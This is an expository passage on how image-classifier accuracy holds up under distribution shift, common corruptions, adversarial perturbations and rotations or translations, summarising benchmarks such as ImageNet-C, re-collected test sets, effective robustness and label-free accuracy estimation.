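# Robustness of neural network accuracy under distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

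## What test accuracy measures and how inputs can change

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. Inputs can change by accident, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a phone moves during a shot, or because someone who gains from a wrong answer alters them deliberately. A neural network can score above 90% on the usual test and still fail on nearly every picture after an adversary makes changes too small for a person to notice. Much of the research uses image classifiers, partly because people can easily check whether a changed picture still shows the same thing.

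### The parts of a classifier

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a neural network might have to label a photograph of a white cat on a kitchen floor as either "cat" or "dog". If the photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the network receives 3,072 numbers. It passes them through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, and the vector of all activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the picture.

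The most common unit is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For a given picture, each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the network behaves as a linear function of its input. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds on the fact that each on/off pattern has its own linear model.

The last hidden layer, just before the output, is the penultimate layer. The output layer turns its representation into one score per label, and these scores are the logits. A function known as softmax then converts logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

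$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. The network predicts the label with the largest value, and that value is its confidence. The formula doesn't measure whether the picture resembles the training data, so the network would also label a photograph of a teapot as a cat or a dog, with some level of confidence.

### What the usual test promises

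To measure accuracy, a developer sets aside labelled pictures that were not used in training and calculates the share that the network labels correctly. This share estimates accuracy beyond the test set only if the test pictures are independent draws from the same probability distribution $P$ over pictures and labels that produced the training data. Clean accuracy is the accuracy measured under these conditions.

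Given the assumption, the estimate is very good. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of test pictures, so four times as many pictures halve the error. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that 10,000 test examples, the size of many popular test sets, put measured accuracy within one percentage point of true accuracy with about 95% confidence, even in the least favourable case. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, requires about 15,000 to rule out an error of that size in one direction with the same confidence. The argument applies to any fixed classifier because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

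Test accuracy is an average, so it does not show which predictions are right. Its guarantee no longer holds when developers reuse the test set, because someone who designs a second model after seeing the first one's score is using information from the test set in the design. The guarantee also covers only the distribution $P$. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

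The same textbook gives a short argument that no learning method can guarantee accuracy on every distribution. Suppose the pictures stay the same but all the labels swap, so that "cat" now means dog. Someone who sees only the new pictures cannot tell that anything has changed, yet a classifier that was right before is now wrong every time. Any claim about accuracy on changed inputs therefore rests on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

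### Shifts in the distribution

A joint distribution over pictures $x$ and labels $y$ factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classify shifts in the usual way, by which factor changes.

| Shift | Stays fixed | Changes | The white cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | Training used photographs; the new inputs are cartoons. A cartoon of the cat is still a cat. |
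| Label | $p(x \mid y)$ | $p(y)$ | Training used equal numbers of cats and dogs; the new inputs come from a clinic that sees mostly dogs. |
| Concept | nothing necessarily | $p(y \mid x)$ | The task is now to separate white animals from black ones. The same photograph needs the label "white". |
| Subpopulation | the task within each group | the mix of groups | Most training photographs were indoor shots; most new ones are outdoor shots. |

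Each kind of shift allows a different repair. Under covariate shift, a developer can retrain with each training picture weighted by the ratio of its probability in the new distribution to its probability in the old one. This requires new pictures but no new labels. The method fails if the new distribution contains pictures that the old one could never have produced, because their weights would have to be infinite. Training only on photographs and then classifying cartoons comes close to this case. Under label shift, a developer can estimate the new label frequencies from the classifier's known pattern of mistakes and the labels it now predicts, provided that it was reasonably accurate to begin with. A sudden concept shift usually requires fresh labels and retraining from scratch.

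Shifted accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data from a different source or under different conditions. It covers changes in all of these factors, so a single figure is not enough to identify which one changed.

### Changes to a single picture

The shifts above are changes in whole populations of pictures. Researchers also alter individual test pictures in ways that should not change the correct label, which lets them control the kind and size of the change.

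Corruption lowers the quality of the picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 types of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. It used the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With corruptions like these, the white cat would appear blurred or behind snowflakes.

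A geometric transformation might instead rotate the picture of the cat by 20 degrees, slide it three pixels to the left, enlarge it or change the viewpoint. Hendrycks and Dietterich put rotation, translation, scaling and tilt into a separate benchmark, which they scored by how often the prediction changed from one frame to the next. A network that answered "dog" in every frame would therefore get a perfect score. Published work uses the word "robustness" for both this kind of consistency and accuracy.

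An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, computed to make a particular network classify it wrongly. For example, a picture of a cat looks the same to a person, but the network outputs "dog". The first papers date from 2013 and 2014. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first appeared in 2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, used the gradient to evade several widely used classifiers. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's output fastest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found barely visible changes that fooled every deep network they tried, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation and a much faster way to produce them.

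An adversarial perturbation, unlike fog, depends on the network it targets. A stored set of adversarial pictures made for one network is therefore a weak test of another, even though Szegedy and colleagues found that many such pictures also cause errors in other networks.

### Norms and budgets

"Small" needs a definition. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, one number for each colour value in the picture. Two measures of its size dominate the field:

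$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The l2 norm measures ordinary distance, combining the changes across the whole picture. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, regardless of how many values change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the adversary's perturbation may have.

Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image may change at once, some up and others down. If they all change by the full 8 steps, the l2 norm of the change is about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives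 a smaller l2 norm of 1, but the l-infinity norm is also 1, about 32 times the budget. Which of two changes is larger can therefore depend on the norm, so a robust accuracy has no clear meaning without its norm and ε.

The right ε depends on the data too. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) used 8/255 for small colour photographs but 0.3, nearly ten times as much, for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues had already justified a similar ε for MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the perturbed digits.

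Neither norm suits geometric transformations. If the white cat moves one pixel to the left, pixel values change by 100 or more out of 255 wherever its fur meets a dark floor tile. A person would barely notice, but the change far exceeds any usual perturbation budget. A network's accuracy within a budget of 8/255 is therefore no evidence about its accuracy under rotation.

### Three accuracies for one model

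Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$, an average over the original distribution. There are three ways to change it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{new distribution } Q: &\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y] \\
\text{random transformation } t \text{ from } T: &\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\;\mathbf{1}[f(t(x))=y] \\
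\text{worst change in a set } S: &\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\min_{t\in S}\;\mathbf{1}[f(t(x))=y]
\end{aligned}
$$

For an adversarial perturbation, $S$ contains every change of the form $t(x)=x+\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$, so the third line is robust accuracy. The third line also applies to a range of rotations. Suppose the network recognises the white cat at 59 of the 61 whole-degree angles from −30° to 30°. The cat then adds 0.97 to the average in the second line and 0 to the average in the third.

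The third accuracy cannot exceed the second if the random transformations all come from $S$. The first has no fixed order relative to the other two, and it can even exceed clean accuracy if the pictures from the new source are easy.

Robust accuracy usually means accuracy when each picture is changed by the δ that is worst for it. Robey and colleagues define it this way, with the minimum inside the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness with the minimum outside the average, which, taken literally, picks a single δ for the entire dataset. If there are two pictures and two possible changes, each of which makes the network misclassify a different picture, accuracy is 0% under the first definition and 50% under the second. Researchers normally can't compute the minimum exactly for a deep network, so they search for a damaging δ and report the remaining accuracy, which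 a better search could lower but not raise.

Accuracy can differ greatly between clean, randomly perturbed and adversarially perturbed inputs. Robey and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.38% of the clean test pictures correctly. Accuracy was 91.31% under random perturbations within the 8/255 budget, with 100 tried for each picture, and 1.25% under perturbations chosen by an attack within the same budget. For 79% of the test pictures, at least 99 of the 100 random perturbations did no harm. Damaging perturbations exist for almost every picture, but they are a very small fraction of those allowed, so random sampling seldom finds them. When the researchers trained a network specifically to withstand most random perturbations, the 79% figure rose to 89%, but accuracy under attack was still below 1%.

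Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a directed change to an input affects a network's output much more than a random one. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of typical size $m$. An adversary who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score lowers it by $\varepsilon m n$. If the direction at each pixel is random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For 3,072 values, the adversary's change is about 55 times larger. Deep networks are not linear, but ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the weighted sum is a fair first approximation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers and proved that they are robust to random noise as long as the boundary between labels does not curve too sharply.

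In an extreme example from Szegedy and colleagues, accuracy on handwritten digits was 51% under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. High accuracy under random noise is therefore almost no evidence of high accuracy under adversarial changes.

### Predictions that stay correct

All of these accuracies are totals, so they don't show what happens to each picture. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, match each clean prediction with the prediction for the altered version of the same picture. Each pair then falls into one of five groups: right then wrong, wrong then right, the same wrong answer twice, two different wrong answers, or right both times (retained-correct).

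Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% when the inputs change. If 5% of the pictures went from right to wrong and none went the other way, then 85% are retained-correct, meaning the network classified them correctly both before and after the change. If 12% went from right to wrong and 7% went from wrong to right, only 78% are retained-correct. The two accuracies alone show only that this share is between 75% and 85%. Even a retained-correct prediction may be less useful than before. If the network's confidence in "cat" drops from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy does not change, but a system that accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.8 will now reject this one.

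An altered input may keep its predicted label even when its internal pathway, the sequence of activation states leading to the prediction, has changed considerably. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) reports measurements of such changes in a speech network whose units emit discrete pulses. Of 699,250 altered inputs that kept their predicted class, 88% changed the activations in the network's second block, and the average change across all of them was 0.58 relative to the original activations. The average is more informative because the 88% counts any change above zero. The sample also includes inputs that kept a wrong class, and the measurements do not show which activations controlled the decision.

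*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares 45 image classifiers trained to resist attack and finds that the defence with the best accuracy also reshaped the networks' representations the most. *Cluster Paths* (2025) groups similar activations in each layer and records which groups an input passes through. Methods like this let researchers compare pathways directly.

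A network may have several sound pathways to the answer "cat", so a change of pathway is not necessarily bad. A network can also keep using a bad pathway when the input changes. The roadside detector gave correct answers on many images from the game engine, and it would probably have continued to after a little blur or a small rotation, because the texture it relied on would still have been there.

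## Predicting accuracy on new natural and corrupted images

If the company had tested its roadside detector on a few hundred labelled photographs of real roads, it would have found the fault before the detector went into a car. For any change that a developer can foresee, the developer can collect a test set that matches the change, measure shifted accuracy on it, and compare the result with what the model's clean accuracy would have predicted. The comparison matters because a model that does well on the new pictures may only be a better classifier everywhere, in which case clean accuracy would have been enough to choose it.

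The test images need to closely match the images the model will see in use. Researchers have built public test sets for some common cases, such as wildlife photographs from camera traps at new sites, satellite images from later years and tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. A hospital with a new scanner still needs pictures from that scanner, but it doesn't need to label many to detect a large drop in accuracy. If a model classifies 75% of the new pictures correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points with 100 pictures and 2.7 with 1,000.

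### New test sets made by the old recipe

Accuracy can fall substantially even on a new test set built to match the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps that had produced the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set. For CIFAR-10, they drew candidates from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the original pictures came, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every model they tried was less accurate on the resulting 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 10,000 ImageNet pictures than on the original sets.

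| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

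Drops this large in test sets of this size can't be due to chance. The results also count against reuse of the test set as the cause, although developers had been tuning models on the same pictures for almost ten years. If reuse were the cause, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have gained little on the new pictures. New accuracy was about 1.69 times original accuracy minus 72.7 points on CIFAR-10, and the slope on ImageNet was 1.11. So each point gained on the original pictures came with more than a point on the new ones, and the models kept almost the same ranking. Recht and colleagues concede that this comparison could not detect a penalty that was equal for all models.

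The remaining possible explanation is the pictures themselves. At least ten workers had judged each ImageNet candidate image, so the researchers knew how often workers picked it as an example of its class. They built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the pictures that workers picked most often (93% of the time on average), 3.2 points lower on a set with an average selection rate of 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the set designed to match the original, with an average selection rate of 73%. This 14-point spread is as wide as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the convolutional networks they tested.

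How often workers picked a picture can't fully explain why the matched set was harder, though. Workers picked the original pictures 71% of the time on average, slightly less often than those in the matched set, so the matched set should have been a little easier. Recht and colleagues did not identify what made it harder. People were about as accurate on the new CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for the networks as they were on the old ones.

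### Corrupted pictures

With artificial corruption, the cause of a drop is known in advance, and the developer can choose its strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich needed a way to add up results over 15 corruptions that differ in difficulty. They divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

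Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, scored 76.7.

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's result and so measures how far accuracy falls. By that measure, robustness did not improve from AlexNet to ResNet and may have declined slightly. Networks with lower clean error didn't always do better on corrupted images. SqueezeNet, a small network, made slightly fewer clean errors than AlexNet but had an mCE of 104.4, compared with AlexNet's 100, and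 made 34% more errors than AlexNet under JPEG compression.

The average also does not show how much scores differ between corruptions. ResNet-50 scored 57 for changes in brightness, 66 for fog and 89 for the blur of frosted glass. For someone who expects fog, the fog result is more useful than the average. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the same corruptions used in the test. This is sensible, since earlier work had found that training on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

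The choice of severity is harder to defend. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that dividing by AlexNet's errors only replaces one arbitrary scale with another. They propose grading distortions by how much each lowers human accuracy. Human accuracy was above chance in only 54 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength in the data they used, which had four people per combination. People could recognise little or nothing in the other 11, so a network's failure there is weak evidence about its usefulness.

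Good results on corrupted images are weak evidence that a model will do well on images from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included both artificially altered images and unaltered images from other sources. Robustness to the artificial changes at most weakly predicted robustness to the natural differences between sources.

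### Clean accuracy as a predictor

Taori and colleagues also worked out how to credit a model only for what its clean accuracy doesn't explain. They compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new pictures, yet it has lost 14 points and the other only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to standard models, giving the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance from the curve:

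$$\rho = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{clean accuracy})$$

The definition is useful only if standard models lie close to a curve. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest neighbours to vision transformers. They plotted each model's clean accuracy against its shifted accuracy on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to make.

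On that scale, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts. For the shift from CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy among 1,060 models. The figure was 99.6% for ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. It was only 53.6% for wildlife photographs from new camera sites among models trained from scratch, although Miller and colleagues list that dataset with the others. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on a small random subset of the data moved it along the line and rarely off it.

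Recht and colleagues had already sketched how such a line could arise. Give each model a skill $s$ and each picture a difficulty $\tau$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of the probit. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy on the whole test set is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

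The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on every test set, so the probit of accuracy on one set is a linear function of the probit of accuracy on another. This assumes that one number describes a model's skill. If two equally accurate models are good at different things, their accuracies can differ after a shift.

Take an invented example:

$$\text{probit(shifted)} = 0.9 \times \text{probit(clean)} - 0.5$$

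A model with a clean accuracy of 85% has a probit of 1.036. The line maps this to 0.433, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 66.7%. If the model scores 75% on the new pictures, its effective robustness is about +8.3 points. That is well beyond the margin of error with 1,000 labelled pictures, but not with 100.

The real values measured by Taori and colleagues were much smaller. Among the accurate models, the best results on re-collected and other natural test sets were about one to two points above the curve, and all of those models had trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. Extra data did not always put a model above the curve. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one was 1.1 points above it and the other was 0.23 points below. Models trained to resist adversarial perturbation did better on video, where each model is scored on its worst frame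 from a run of nearly identical ones. On one video dataset they averaged 6.7 points above the curve. But where Taori and colleagues could compare them with ordinary versions of the same network, their worst-frame accuracy was 8.5 points lower, because they had lost so much accuracy overall. Positive effective robustness therefore doesn't justify choosing a model unless its accuracy under the shift is also higher.

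Some recent papers use "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. This ratio and the distance from a fitted line can rank models in opposite orders. On the invented line, a model that goes from 85% to 70% has an effective robustness of +3.3 points and a ratio of 0.82, while one that goes from 95% to 82% has −1.7 points and a ratio of 0.86. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses the ratio, warns that the two definitions conflict, and reports a real case. In a set of small vision transformers that had learned to copy another network's attention maps, the ratio rose steadily with the length of training, but robustness measured as distance from a fitted line fell.

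### Where the line fails

For the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found no linear trend that could predict a model's accuracy at a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new one. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and accuracy on slides from the training hospitals did not predict which models depended on those details.

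The line also fit poorly when simple Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, explaining only 44% of the variation. When the researchers matched the noise's correlations between pixels to those of real images, the figure rose to 93%. This agrees with their theory. They proved that, for linear classifiers and normally distributed data, the line holds approximately when the shift moves the data in a random direction chosen independently of the models and scales its spread by the same factor in every direction. Simple Gaussian noise doesn't meet the scaling condition because it adds spread in directions where natural images have almost none. The proof also fails if someone chooses the direction after seeing the models, as an adversary does.

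Shifted accuracy can even fall as clean accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label, can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can use the nuisance features to fit the noisy examples. This reduces accuracy only slightly while those features behave as they did in training, but much more when they change. Shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general, make the problem worse because models tend to learn them instead of harder features that would still work after the shift.

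A high correlation may be misleading. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) took census records from several US states and Puerto Rico, turned each record into a sentence, and used a language model to convert the sentence into a vector. They then trained classifiers on the vectors to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Many of the classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. The accuracy of such a classifier is just the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all classifiers that give the same constant answer land on one point in the plot. If enough of them land there, a line can fit well even though they have learned nothing. Checking how often each classifier predicts each label reveals the problem.

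### What broad pretraining changed

The line describes models trained on the same data, but many current models start from much broader data. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images paired with text. To classify an image, it converts the image and a short description of each label, such as "a photo of a cat", into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. It can therefore classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task's own dataset.

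Miller and colleagues included two CLIP models in their CIFAR-10 comparison and found them slightly above the line. ImageNet models used zero-shot were even further above it. Fine-tuning a pretrained model, which means training it further on the task's own pictures, could remove much of this difference. Fine-tuned ImageNet models were more accurate on both old and new CIFAR-10 pictures, but they returned to the line. The same happened with satellite images. With wildlife photographs, however, fine-tuned models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

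Researchers disagree about what explains an advantage like CLIP's. Varied pretraining data may teach a model to recognise things in ways that still work when the images come from a new source. Or the data may simply have included pictures like those in the test, so that the test was a shift for other models but not for CLIP. The wildlife result fits either explanation. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles taught the models to cope with new viewpoints, which would be of little use for satellite images taken from straight above. But ImageNet also has many outdoor photographs and little that resembles a satellite image. The direct way to separate the two explanations is to remove everything that resembles the test set from the pretraining data and train again. Comparing released models can't separate them, because the models also differ in size and training method.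 Until the question is settled for a given task, it is safer to assume that the advantage extends only to the kinds of pictures common on the web, and to test separately for anything else, such as medical scans.

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, had a zero-shot accuracy of 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on the re-collected version. Recht and colleagues' formula for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 53.9% on the re-collected version for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. By this rough comparison, CLIP is 7 points above the prediction, several times the best margins from 2020. It scored 46.1% on sketches, 47.9% on photographs selected because an ordinary network had misclassified them, and 74.0% on cartoons, toys and other renditions. A high score is easier to reach on the renditions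 because that test set has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

CLIP averaged 57.2% accuracy on the four natural test sets but only 25.5% on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted images. Huang and colleagues also tried more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP's predictions during use, without labels. The best method on the natural sets raised the average to 63.0%, and a different method raised accuracy on corrupted images to 30.9%. Two methods that did well on some natural sets fell below 5% on corrupted images.

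Everyday edits, such as JPEG compression, contrast changes and blur, do less damage. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested nine such edits, at strengths meant to match realistic editing, on four CLIP models and two of Meta's DINOv2 models, which learn from unlabelled pictures. All six models' representations shifted noticeably, and glass blur reduced the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Vision transformers were steadier than older convolutional designs of similar size. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with how far an edit moved a picture's representation. A developer could use this relationship to predict the damage from a new edit, but would first need some labelled pictures to fit the line.

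CLIP and DINOv2 are no longer new, and larger models may do better. A 2026 model still needs its own test.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

New images are often easy to collect but expensive to label, for instance when only a pathologist can label them, so several methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) needs one model and its clean labelled data. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 clean pictures. The developer finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on exactly 900 of the 1,000, say 0.72, and then counts the new pictures on which its confidence exceeds that threshold. If the count is 780 of 1,000, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method assumes that confidence falls as errors rise.

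*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes another method, which compares several models. When the models' clean and shifted accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer on clean and shifted data tend to lie on nearly the same line. Agreement rates require no labels, so a developer can fit the line to them and use it to estimate a model's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy.

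The estimates can be close on mild shifts. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found that ATC was off by an average of 1.3 points on one re-collected CIFAR-10 set and 4.6 on another. Their own method, ALSA, uses the logits, which carry information that softmax discards, and learns from clean data which regions of logit space contain mostly correct predictions. One version cut the error on the second set to 0.6 points. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, ATC was off by 2.3 points and the better version of ALSA by 4.2.

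In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, with ten methods, 29 shifted test sets and 1,444 models. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy on each shifted test set, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order. They counted a method as effective on a test set if it scored above 0.7.

| Shifted test set | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
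|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife, new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Faces, blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still score 1, because the score measures only ranking. The methods rank models well on artificial corruptions, where most earlier papers had tested them, but badly on several of the shifts that matter most in practice. Agreement ranked the models in roughly reverse order of accuracy on the slides from the new hospital, for which Miller and colleagues had found no linear trend.

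The results for faces come from a shortcut that the models learned. They had to say whether a person was blond, and nearly all blond people in the training data were women, so they learned to treat sex as a sign of hair colour. This made them confidently wrong about blond men, and a method that estimates accuracy from confidence then overestimates it. Yu and colleagues also split another dataset by category, with no shortcut involved. The five methods they tried mostly ranked the models well there, which suggests that small groups were not the problem in themselves.

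Huang and colleagues later found that both CLIP's average confidence and the spread of its predictions over the labels correlated strongly with its accuracy on a batch of pictures. Their benchmark covers natural shifts, fine-grained categories, corruptions and changes in the order of labels, but it includes no test set built around a shortcut. If a developer suspects a shortcut, as with the blond men, labelling even 100 pictures from the affected group is a better check than any of these estimates.

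## Measuring accuracy under rotation, translation and scaling

A developer can test a network under rotation using thousands of rotated copies of pictures that already have labels, whereas slides from a new hospital need new labels. But the measured accuracy depends on how the developer makes the copies, and on whether a picture counts as a failure when the network gets only one of its copies wrong.

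### Setting up the test

The range of transformations should match the changes expected in use and must leave the correct label unchanged. A fixed traffic camera may tilt by a few degrees, while a satellite photograph can have any orientation. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a test on digits can't include a half-turn.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe a rotation by an angle $\theta$ followed by a shift. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at $(u, v)$ moves to

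$$
\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta_u \\ \delta_v \end{pmatrix}
$$

With a rotation of 30 degrees and no shift, a pixel at (10, 0) moves to (8.66, 5), which is between two pixel positions, so the software has to interpolate. The common bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This blurs fine detail slightly, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from the blur. For a rough check, the developer can rotate pictures and rotate them back, which leaves the blur without the rotation. Shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation.

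Rotation and translation also leave part of the frame empty. Engstrom and colleagues filled it with black, and also tried a mirror image of the border. The choice affects the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black fill, had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% when tested with black fill, but 40.6% with mirrored borders.

Another option is a circular shift, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. Circular shifts are convenient for research because no information is lost, but no camera produces them. When a camera turns slightly, some of the scene leaves the frame and new scenery enters. A developer can imitate this by moving a cropping window across a larger photograph. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* and *Alias-Free ViT* describe designs with perfect or nearly perfect consistency under circular shifts,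 but *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that this consistency doesn't carry over to camera-like shifts. In a network that is fully consistent under circular shifts, moving the cropping window by one pixel still noticeably changed the representation of about one picture in ten. Shifman and Weiss used only photographs in which the object stayed inside every crop, so a missing object was not the cause.

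### Random, grid and gradient searches

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width and height, which is 3 pixels for the two small datasets and 24 for ImageNet. They measured average accuracy with one random transformation per picture, then searched for a harmful transformation in three ways:

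- The grid search tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations.
- The worst-of-10 search drew ten random combinations and kept the most harmful.
- The gradient search started from a random combination and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are.

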